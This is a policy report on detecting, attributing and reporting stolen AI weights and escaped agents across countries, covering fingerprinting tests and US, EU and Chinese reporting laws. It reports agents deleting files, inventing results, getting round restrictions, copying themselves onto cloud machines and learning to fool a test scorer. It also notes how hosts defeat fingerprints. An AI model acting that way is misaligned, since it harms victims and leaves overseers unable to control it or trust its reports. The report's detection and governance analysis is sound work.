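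Before publishing, the team told several Canadian government bodies about the threat. It invited other governments to get in touch, but they first had to hear about the work some other way.

### Looking for public traces

Outside researchers can look for public traces of an AI system, though they cannot read a developer's logs or a cloud company's bills. This is open-source intelligence, the collection and analysis of publicly available information. *Signals in the Noise*, which draws on 14 expert interviews, proposes applying it to AI systems outside human control. It lists 12 kinds of trace, including users' published conversations with AI systems, activity in public code projects, and entries in incident databases. How much an outsider can see depends heavily on where the system runs.

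| Where the agent runs | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|
| In a company's own cloud account | Almost nothing, unless the company exposes its logs by mistake |
| Inside a software vendor's product | The vendor's security record and any published list of components |
| On a local computer, using a model in the cloud | Connections to the model's provider, for someone with a view of the network |
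| Entirely on the operator's own hardware | Close to nothing, apart from code it leaves in public projects |

One interviewee called monitoring traffic to the companies that run leading models "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". The same person said such models need at least eight to sixteen specialised chips, so relatively few companies can run them. An agent that depends on one of these companies has to keep connecting to it.

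This method is of limited use because huge numbers of lawful programs make the same connections, so only extreme volumes or odd timing would stand out. *Signals in the Noise* suggests that monitors would not need privileged access. That seems too optimistic, because those who can see such traffic are mostly network operators, model companies and intelligence services. A stolen model running on the thief's own chips would make no such connections.

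Several interviewees doubted that models on cheap local hardware could do much harm yet. The worm weakens that argument, since its model fitted on a single chip. Another interviewee, a security engineer, had spent years trying to flag abnormal behaviour automatically and said "we never really succeeded at that". Looking for known patterns had worked better, but a new kind of agent has no known pattern to look for.

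*Signals in the Noise* appeared in June, shortly before the escapes became public, and describes its methods as untested on real events. The July break-in does little to support them, because Hugging Face's own staff found it. The Claude model's malicious package on PyPI supports them better, because it was a public trace that automatic checks caught, although they identified it only as malware.

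### The Loss of Control Observatory

The largest working example of open-source detection is the Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation. It searches X for posts in which users describe AI systems deceiving them or ignoring instructions, and keeps only those that include an image or a link to a conversation. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) explains the method.

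Between October 2025 and March 2026, the search collected 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. A stronger model then scored each of these from 0 to 9, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, and 895 scored 5 or more. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

Most of the incidents involved coding assistants and other agents with a user nearby. Agents deleted files, invented results or got round restrictions, and the damage was usually small or reversible. In a few cases an agent set up a second agent without permission, once on cloud machines, but none of the cases that Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe involved stolen weights. In the highest-scoring incident, at 8, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code.

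The first filter deliberately lets through many false alarms, and only about one in 205 of the posts it kept went on to score 5. It is unknown how many of the final 698 incidents are false. Shaffer Shane and colleagues name faked screenshots, exaggerated stories, ordinary errors and undisclosed experiments as possible causes, and accept that some will have got through. Of the 698, 516 scored exactly 5, which allows for partial evidence or some doubt about credibility.

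The researchers checked the scoring model against two human experts on 52 posts. The experts agreed with each other at 0.70 and the model agreed with their joint verdict at 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The model reads posts about as well as the experts do. But the experts were judging the same posts, so the test does little to show whether the events happened. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), a different project, warns that language models sometimes invent details and bunch their scores together when they classify incidents.

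The trend is slightly easier to trust than the individual cases. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the study, from 65 to 319, while posts passing the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think that worse behaviour or heavier use of agents may explain this, but so may better reporting by users. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents for July, almost double June's count, and Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) puts the total for 2026 at over 1,600 by then. July's count was about the same as in February and March, so if the method has not changed, monthly incidents fell sharply in between.

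A more basic limit on using the Observatory to warn another country is that its reports come from people who know they are using an AI system and choose to post about it. It won't include reports from a hospital that can't tell what has broken into its systems, or from a thief running a stolen model. Screenshots also rarely show where the computers are. The Observatory is more useful for helping governments see which kinds of behaviour are becoming common, and AISI, which funds it according to The News International, is well placed to receive that information.

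### What governments can find out for themselves

Intelligence services can intercept traffic, watch known criminal groups and recruit informants, so they may learn about a theft that the developer has missed. No public account of the 2026 escapes describes an intelligence service discovering one. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose borrowing a method from intelligence work, in which analysts agree on warning signs in advance and check for them regularly. This would help a government interpret reports, but the government would still need to receive them. Fischer and Presta observe in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an escape.

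AISI's own tests are an exception, because the government runs the model and holds the logs. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues more generally that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what the models can do. The 2026 escapes support that view, because developers found many of them late or by accident.

### Rules for knowing cloud customers

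A government could learn more by requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, as banks must, and to report suspicious use. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

The identity checks were based on an executive order from January 2021, and the reports on training were based largely on another from October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The department had not issued a final rule by mid-2025, and the proposal was not binding, so cloud companies could largely decide for themselves how carefully to check customers who were not under sanctions.

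The proposed rule would have been poorly suited to these incidents even if it had been in force. It required reports about training, but a stolen model is already trained, and running it takes far less computing power than training it. Identity checks would help investigators trace a thief who rents machines in their own name, but would do little about a copy that breaks into a machine, because the account would be in the lawful customer's name.

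Palisade's chain of copies shows the difficulty with small and foreign hosts. The researchers rented machines from HyperStack in Canada, Spheron in the United States and Finland, and JarvisLabs in India. Only Spheron supplied both the sending and receiving machines for a copy. In a real incident, the other two companies would each have seen a large file arrive or leave and a chip become busy. A reporting rule in one country might cover only one of the three companies, and that country's government would then receive a report about one machine and nothing about the others.

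These rules would not apply to hosts with no customers to identify, such as a university with a few powerful machines or a private person with a good graphics card. If a published model is running there, there may also be no developer watching it. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent incident reporting for such models and agents, and cites the worm as a reason. Until something like that exists, the first report about a copy on one of these machines will probably come from a victim, who may be in another country and may not know that a model was involved.

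## Establishing which model it is and which country it is in

Before anyone can send a useful warning, they need to know whose model is running and where the computers are. With that information, officials can tell which developer may be able to stop the model or explain what it has done, and which government can reach the machines.

Investigators have four main ways to match an unknown model to a developer, and their choice depends mostly on what they can obtain.

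| Method | What investigators need from the suspect model | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | The weights file | Its own weights, or measurements taken from them |
| Planted fingerprints | A way to send it questions | Secret questions that it planted before the theft |
| Statistical tests on outputs | A way to send it questions, or a lot of its text | Access to the original model |
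| Matching accounts and infrastructure | Logs, network addresses, payment records | Its own logs |

In the A/B/C/D example, the host or the police in C may be able to copy the weights file. The hospital in D normally can't even send the model a question, so it has only its own logs.

### Comparing the weights

A model's training starts from random numbers, and a copy of the model keeps traces of them even after much further training. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses these traces to compare 21 published models of the same design. The test pairs each internal unit of one model with the most similar unit of another. The units pair up in their original order if one model derives from the other, and in random order if the two are unrelated, so the test can give the exact probability that unrelated models would match as closely by chance.

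The test found all 69 related pairs among the 210 it examined. One of the models had been trained further on 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third as many as in its original training. A thief can disguise the weights so that this test fails, so Zhu and colleagues built a second test that works despite such disguises but doesn't give exact probabilities. Neither test counts distillation as a link between models, which suits a warning about stolen weights.

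Compression does little harm to this method. It usually means quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. In Cisco's own test, its free tool *Model Provenance Kit* recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantised copy. It got 4 of 111 pairs wrong, all involving drastically rebuilt models. Cisco chose the pairs, so investigators should expect somewhat worse results. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two weight-based measures fell clearly on some fine-tuned models, while others stayed high.

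Most of these comparisons show that two models are related but not which came first. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) determines the order by adding a third model from the same family. Models fine-tuned from one parent usually move away from it in different directions, but measured from one child, the parent and the other child lie in a similar direction. This method correctly identified the parent in 95.3% of decisions on a set of 176 published models. For an unreleased model, only the developer is likely to have the third model that the method needs.

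### Planted fingerprints

A developer can train a model to give odd answers to secret questions, then put those questions to a suspect model. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes an earlier scheme with 1,024 such questions. For example, the expected answer to a question about the official language of Germany is "Deutsch". A single odd answer could be chance, so the developer counts how many of the suspect model's answers match the expected ones. If the developer uses a different set of questions and answers for each customer's copy, the matches also show whose copy leaked.

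Planted answers usually survive ordinary changes to a model. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) found that they still worked after quantisation, and that most models kept them after fine-tuning on two other datasets. But *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) showed that a determined host could defeat ten published schemes, eight of them every time. The absence of planted answers is therefore only weak evidence that a host is not running the model.

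### Statistical tests on a model's answers

If the developer planted nothing in the model to identify it, investigators can compare its answers to ordinary questions with the original model's. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, select 40 multiple-choice questions from a pool of 3,000, looking for ones that the original model consistently answers wrongly in a way that an unrelated model does not. Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared correct answers, which any good model will give. In one illustration, a related model agreed with the original on 39 of the 40 questions and an unrelated model on 10. With randomly chosen questions, the figures were 32 and 21.

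When its threshold allowed 1% of unrelated pairs to match, Stemma identified 87.8% of related pairs, including fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled models. Four rival tests identified between 7% and 19%. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, far fewer than a leading model has, and Zhang and colleagues did not test a host that was trying to evade detection. Because they count some distilled models as related, a match may not show whether a model is a stolen copy or an imitation.

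One of those rivals, a test by Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, did far better in a study by Li and colleagues, where it caught 146 of 160 derived models with one false match in 2,400. Zhang and colleagues got lower figures partly because they included models that had changed more and often put questions to the original and the suspect in different formats. When they used the same raw format for both, the best rival caught about 82%. An investigator who reaches a suspect model through the host's own chat page can't choose the format, so the lower figures are the safer guide.

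Other results suggest caution. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) reports that a test of whether two models are related scored perfectly during development. On new models, it could judge only half of the pairs, and it identified half of the related pairs among those. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites a study that found output checks unreliable when a host substitutes a quantised model or makes only a partial substitution.

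A victim might have text that an agent left behind but no way to query the model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers a test for this situation, which uses the order of a developer's training data to check whether the text came from that developer's model. But the test requires either a lot of text or retraining several models, so it is poorly suited to the first day of an incident.

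### Matching accounts and infrastructure

During an escape, the weights stay with the developer, so investigators have to compare logs. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their logs through a shared storage account and a server name. Fine-tuning and compression don't affect this kind of evidence, because it concerns the computers and accounts the model used.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the same method on a larger scale. The company linked about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. It used network addresses, details attached to requests, shared payment methods and, in some cases, observations from other companies. This case involved distillation, but investigators could use the same kinds of evidence to trace a thief. Anthropic expressed high confidence in its attributions but published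 no error rate, so their reliability is harder to judge than that of the laboratory tests.

### How people recognised LLaMA and miqu

People recognised two early leaks of weights without these statistical tests. In February 2023, Meta began sharing its LLaMA models with approved researchers. Within weeks, someone posted a download link labelled as LLaMA on the message board 4chan. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta did not deny the leak. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* adds that the leaker had left in a unique code meant for tracing leakers, though no other account confirms this.

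Meta tried to remove the copies by complaining to GitHub, a site for sharing code, in a letter of 20 March (Meta, 2023). GitHub applied the complaint to a network of 403 linked repositories, but this did not affect copies people had already downloaded through file-sharing networks.

The second model was harder to identify. On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a strong model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, users noticed that it expected prompts in the format used by Mistral, a French developer, and guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. He suggested that the poster "might consider attribution" but did not demand the model's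 removal.

Mensch also said that Mistral had built the model from Meta's Llama 2, and the test by Zhu and colleagues later confirmed the link. A government that relied on the weights alone could therefore have contacted Meta in the United States instead of Mistral in Paris, which knew about the leaked copy.

*Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports that country-of-origin labels can hide what a model was built on. Cisco gives the example of Composer 2, a model from the American coding tool Cursor, built partly on the Chinese model Kimi 2.5. If someone stole a model like that, the warning should go first to the company that did the latest training, because the theft would be in its logs.

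### How often a match is wrong

Even a test with low error rates can produce mostly false matches when few of the models searched are stolen copies. Suppose investigators search 100,000 models, of which 100 are copies of the stolen one, using a test that catches 95% of copies and wrongly matches 1% of other models. They would expect to find 95 of the copies but also to wrongly match 999 other models, so only about 9% of the matches would be correct.

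| Stage | Stolen copies | Other models | Share that are stolen copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Matched by one test | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| Matched by two independent tests | About 90 | About 10 | 90% |

Each match multiplies the odds by 95, the ratio of the two rates. The odds start at 1 to 999, so one match raises them to 95 to 999, a probability of 8.7%, and a second raises them to 9,025 to 999, a probability of 90%.

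The second test helps this much only if its errors are independent of the first test's. Two tests that compare answers might both wrongly match the same unrelated model, and the true figure could then stay near 8.7%. A match on the weights and a payment record are much closer to being independent.

The probability before the test matters just as much. If the developer's logs indicate a 50% chance that its weights went to a particular machine, one match there raises the probability to 99%. It therefore makes sense to use these tests on a short list of suspected machines drawn from logs.

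At Stemma's published rates, one match in the 1-in-1,000 search has about an 8% chance of being correct. At the rates Li and colleagues measured for the Nikolic test, the chance is 69%, but that figure is based on a single false match, and a second would have lowered it to 52%.

In January 2026, a false match led to a public dispute in South Korea. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that the head of another AI company accused the developer Upstage of deriving its model from a Chinese one. He had found 96.8% similarity in parts of the LayerNorm parameters, a small set of numbers that keep the model's calculations in a stable range. Upstage's chief executive replied that these parameters made up about 0.0004% of the model, as Digital Today reports, and that unrelated models also score as similar on this measure.

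Upstage showed its training records to experts the next day, and the accuser apologised the day after that, saying he had gone public before cross-checking. *Solar vs GLM*, his side's analysis, concludes that LayerNorm alone is not enough to determine whether one model derives from another. The dispute ended in three days because Upstage was willing to open its records, which a developer accused by a foreign government might refuse to do.

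If accusations of theft were based on one match from a broad search, about eleven in twelve would be wrong. One match is still enough for a provisional warning that asks C to have the host save the machine's records and look more closely, since a mistake would do little harm. A statement that the machine is running a particular developer's stolen model should wait for a different kind of evidence or confirmation from the developer's records. Even at 90% confidence, one such statement in ten would be wrong, which is too many if the statement accuses another government. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn against using their score as the sole basis for attribution.

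Countries can warn each other about the attack itself before establishing any of this. If the hospital's logs show commands coming from a server in C, C can investigate the server before anyone knows which model is involved.

### Finding the computers

To locate the model, investigators often start with a network address in the victim's logs. Public registers show which company holds the address, and that company's records should show which data centre uses it and which customer is renting the machine. Databases that estimate a country from an address are faster but less reliable, because a company can register addresses in one country and use them in another.

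Response times give a rough check on a machine's location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a machine that replies within 10 milliseconds, counting the trip both ways, can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. This can rule out another continent but often not a neighbouring country.

All of these methods may find only a relay, a machine that passes on traffic so that the recipient sees the relay's address instead of the sender's. Anthropic found one relay service that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and spread requests across Anthropic's own service and several cloud platforms. To get past a relay, investigators need records from whoever hosts it, and those records may lead to another relay in another country.

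A customer's address doesn't reliably show where the machine is. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China gets around export controls on AI chips through the cloud, so a customer in China can be using chips in another country. The name and address on an account may also be false.

Cloud companies also rent from one another, so the company hosting a model may not control the building where it runs. In October 2026, intruders exploited a security incident at a cloud supplier used by Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for customers, and got into Fireworks' development machines. Yam News (2026) reports that they ran their own workloads there. After an earlier intrusion that month, Fireworks had found no unauthorised access to customers' models, but by 10 November it had confirmed that outsiders had accessed incomplete weights belonging to some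 customers. In such a case, the supplier may have to say where the machines are, and the company that owns the weights may be in yet another country.

A model's weights do not reveal where it is running. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026) found number patterns in six Chinese models that matched a particular generation of Nvidia chips. This is evidence, but not proof, that the developers trained the models on those chips. The patterns point to a type of hardware used to make the models, but that hardware could have been anywhere.

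### Which governments should be told

In the A/B/C/D example, each government has a different practical reason to hear about the incident and needs different evidence. Relays and false customer details can involve more countries.

| Country | Why its government should know | When to tell it |
|---|---|---|
| A, the developer's country | The developer may have records, and can stop an escaped agent | Once there is a plausible match |
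| B, the cloud company's seat | Its courts can make the company identify the machine and customer | When the company will not do so voluntarily, or cannot act alone |
| C, the data centre's site | Its authorities can seize the machine | Provisionally once the evidence points there, firmly once the host confirms the site |
| D, the hospital's country | People there are at risk | At once, whichever model it is |
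| A relay's country | Records there may lead to the next machine | Once investigators trace an address to it |
| The customer's country | Police there may be able to find the person responsible | Once something besides the account details supports the address |

The country where a stolen or self-copied model is running has the strongest claim to be notified. But investigators in another country may at first know only that the model's internet address belongs to a company from a third country. They should ask the company directly where the machine is, because it can probably look this up in minutes, whereas a request through the company's government could take days. If the company can only narrow the location down to two countries, both should get a provisional warning.

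If an escaped agent is using the server in C, contacting A becomes more urgent. C still needs to know, because the server's records may show other victims.

When copies are running in several countries, the government of each country needs a warning, because telling only one leaves the copies elsewhere running. If the copies spread as fast as they did in Palisade's experiment, a sender that waited for full confirmation before each warning would always be behind. A country that appears in the logs as the next target should therefore get a provisional warning before the copy arrives.

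## What AI laws require the developer to report

The developer usually knows most about a stolen model or an escaped agent, so a government often can't warn another country unless the developer has reported the incident to it. As of December 2026, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require leading developers to report certain incidents, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. China also requires reporting, but mainly of illegal content. The American laws don't require a developer to report stolen weights until the theft has led to death, injury or enormous damage.

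| Law | In force | Main deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027, with many duties starting in 2028 | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
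| EU AI Act | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Five days for exfiltrated weights, under the Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China's generative-AI measures | Since August 2023 | No fixed number of hours | The "relevant" authorities | Set mostly by other laws |

### One definition in three states

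The California and New York laws apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that the developer of such a model must report:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies the weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
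- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The law sets the scale at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.
- Loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

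The final text of the RAISE Act, in the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, has the same list. Arnold and Llerena (2026) report in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis for the legal research institute LawAI, that Illinois uses the same definition. They point out that three of the four triggers require actual harm. The deception trigger can apply before anyone is hurt, but only if all of its conditions are met at once.

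### Deadlines, contents and fines

California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives 72 hours, and this period can start earlier, because it runs from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In both states, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

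Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* gives the reporting deadline as 72 hours, or 24 hours for some incidents. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that many of the law's duties don't begin until 2028.

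The reports can contain very little detail. California and New York both require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Neither state requires the developer to report where the model is running, which network addresses it has used, or whether the developer can stop it. A developer could therefore comply without mentioning country C. New York could fix this without new legislation. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) shows that the office may add reporting requirements by rule, including information gathered after an incident.

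California and New York can fine only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any developer they can fine. Smaller frontier developers must still report but face no fine if they don't. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) gives the same fine amounts for Illinois as for New York.

California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and Illinois exempts some. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary starting in 2027, and New York's office must start in 2028. These summaries will combine incidents and remove names, so a foreign government could use them to follow trends but not to find a machine.

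Victims may also be able to use the state systems. California and New York both let "a member of the public" report a critical safety incident, and neither text limits this to residents. A hospital in D that suspected an American model could therefore file a report with California's emergency office. The office must review developers' reports, but reviewing the hospital's would be optional.

### The EU's five-day deadline

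Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold.

The Code of Practice turns this into specific deadlines, counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

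| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration or self-exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer must then update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The developer must also describe the chain of events and identify the model, which makes these reports more useful to another country than the American ones.

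act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* traces this duty to Commitment 9 of the Code's safety and security chapter. It adds that, according to the Commission, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though it doubts whether this will hold in practice.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code in 2025, and Meta refused. A developer that hasn't signed can rely on the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Theft of weights is not on that list. The Commission might argue that losing the weights is serious harm to property, but the developer could reasonably disagree, and the five days could pass before they resolved the dispute.

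### China, the UK and Washington

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a 2024 paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists China among the places that had enacted or proposed mandatory reporting of AI incidents. China's Interim Measures for generative-AI services require providers to report any illegal content they find and any users who exploit the service for illegal activities. The measures apply only to services offered to the public in China. They would therefore not require a Chinese developer to report stolen weights or an agent that escaped from an internal test, although China's general cybersecurity rules might.

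The UK has no AI law that requires developers to report these incidents. AISI tests models by agreement with their developers and may learn of an incident through that work, but it has no legal power to demand a report.

The United States has no federal reporting duty either, though members of Congress have proposed several. H.R. 9477, as summarised by the policy-tracking service PRIA, would require developers to report theft of weights, unauthorised access to them and attempts by a model to evade oversight. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the detailed rules. If a risk was imminent or continuing, the commerce secretary would have to notify congressional leaders within 48 hours.

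PYMNTS describes a broader draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, under which incident reports would also go to the Commerce Department. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would set up only a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws. Of these bills, H.R. 9477 would be the most helpful to a country hosting a stolen model, because the federal government would receive a report before anyone had been hurt.

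### Testing the laws on two cases

Soon after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in, Arnold and Llerena considered whether the deception trigger covered it. They thought OpenAI's agents might have deceived the company, but public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The break-in arguably happened outside a test designed to elicit it, because OpenAI meant the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company. The catastrophic-risk condition was the hardest to meet, since the financial harm was limited and nobody was injured. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

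Later evidence somewhat strengthens the case for a duty to report. The agents' main aim, learning how to fool the test's scorer, looks much more like deceiving the developer, though it is still debatable whether a scorer counts as "controls or monitoring". It is also unclear whether the risk condition is met. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers autonomous cyberattacks and evading the developer's control, both of which happened here, but only where they could lead to harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

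OpenAI published its technical report 37 days after the companies found the link. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident. In that time, a developer could easily have decided in good faith that the deception trigger did not apply, then later learned from its own investigation that it did.

The EU's five-day category fits the break-in better. OpenAI learned of its role on 20 July, so a first report would have been due by 25 July. However, the AI Act excludes research and testing of models before they go on the market. Arnold and Llerena identify the models involved as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covered at least the unreleased model. Either way, the Commission couldn't have fined OpenAI that week, because its power to issue fines began on 2 August.

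If investigators found a developer's stolen weights running on a rented machine in C and nobody had been hurt, none of the American triggers would apply. The theft trigger requires death or injury, and the deception trigger requires the model to deceive the developer, but here the thief deceived the developer. Even if the copy broke into the hospital in D and took every patient's records, the developer would not have to report anything unless a patient was physically harmed or the losses were enormous.

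| | Hugging Face break-in | Stolen weights found abroad, nobody hurt |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Arguable, and only under the deception trigger | No report |
| EU, developer has signed the Code | Probably, unless the exclusion for testing applies | Report within five days |
| EU, developer has not signed | Disputed | Disputed |
| China's generative-AI measures | No report | No report |

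(The table assumes that each law was in force and covered the developer.)

### How legislators narrowed the triggers

California and New York both started with much broader reporting triggers. In July 2025, *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, described a version in which any unauthorised copying of the weights was reportable, even if it injured no one. Loss of control was reportable if it damaged property, and the deception trigger did not depend on catastrophic risk. That version would have required a developer to report the silent theft within 15 days, and probably the Hugging Face break-in too.

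By September, legislators had restricted several triggers to incidents that cause harm. A second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

New York made a similar change after its legislature passed the RAISE Act. The original version required developers to report theft, accidental release or "escape" of a model's weights, according to the National Law Review. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* adds that they also had to report a model acting autonomously without a user's request. Developers had to report any of these events only if it suggested that the model could cause critical harm, whether or not harm had occurred.

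Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the Act into line with California's. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reports, though reports will rarely be due, and lowered the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

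### Where to set the threshold

Arnold and Llerena argue for a lower threshold mainly because governments require reports to find out what happened. A developer may not know whether its model was deceptive, or how much the risk has increased, until it has investigated. If the duty to report applies only after the developer has settled those questions, the government may never receive the facts that would answer them. And the government will usually already know about an incident that has killed people or caused $1 billion of damage.

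One proposal would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even if no harm results, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures. To limit the work of reporting, developers would file a simple first notice and add details after the emergency. They would report less urgent events periodically.

Industry groups opposed even the narrower California bill. In the committee's September analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days, and that a $1 million penalty is too high for a paperwork error. The objection about missing facts is weak, because the law requires only a short description and lets a developer amend its report. The groups also worried that criminals or foreign adversaries could obtain the confidential risk assessments that developers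 must send to the state. This concern applies to theft reports too, since a detailed one might show how the thief got in. A first notice could report that the weights are missing without including those details.

A low threshold could also produce too many reports. If 20,000 of the episodes that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating in September had to be reported over a year, officials would receive about 80 every working day and would probably miss the important ones. But a trigger based on the developer's or the computer owners' consent would exclude nearly all misbehaviour inside a company. Bouke counted about one public incident a month. The true number is certainly higher, but an office that could handle a few reports a week would probably be enough.

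The most difficult objection is that a company that has to report whatever its tests reveal may test less, as Arnold and Llerena acknowledge. Anthropic found its four break-ins by searching old records that no law required it to search, and a company afraid of fines might not have searched them. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum testing requirements and would let companies anonymize and combine some reports. Minimum testing would help, but anonymous reports would be useless to C, which needs to know whose model is on the machine and whom to call. Protecting developers from punishment for what they report promptly would be a better incentive.

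*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries to help design an incident reporting system for the United States, but it leaves out incidents in which outsiders compromise a model, and so excludes theft of weights. Yet theft may be the easiest AI incident to define. There is a strong case for a low reporting threshold for theft because a developer can usually tell whether someone has taken its weights, thefts should be rare, and waiting for an injury before reporting uses up the time in which C could still act.

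### Whether the authority can tell another country

None of these laws requires the authority that receives a report to warn another country. They differ in whether it may do so.

California's emergency office and attorney general may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The list does not include foreign governments. The federal government could pass the warning on to other countries, but the state doesn't have to send it the report. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. The Act does not define that phrase, so it could include a foreign government. In practice, a state agency would probably go through the federal government, which is responsible for foreign relations.

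Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict what agencies can share from companies' assessments of their internal AI use. Such an assessment might contain the first sign that an agent was getting past its limits, and they warn that the assessment could end up "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

The 24-hour rule in California and New York comes closest to having developers report directly to another country. It lets the developer choose an appropriate authority with jurisdiction, and the wording does not limit the choice to American agencies. If a model were endangering patients in country D, D's police would be a sensible choice. But the rule applies only to critical safety incidents, so in most cases somebody would already have been hurt.

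Neither the California nor the New York text prohibits a developer from warning C directly. But an employee who did so without the company's approval would be taking a risk, because SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues, but not to foreign governments.

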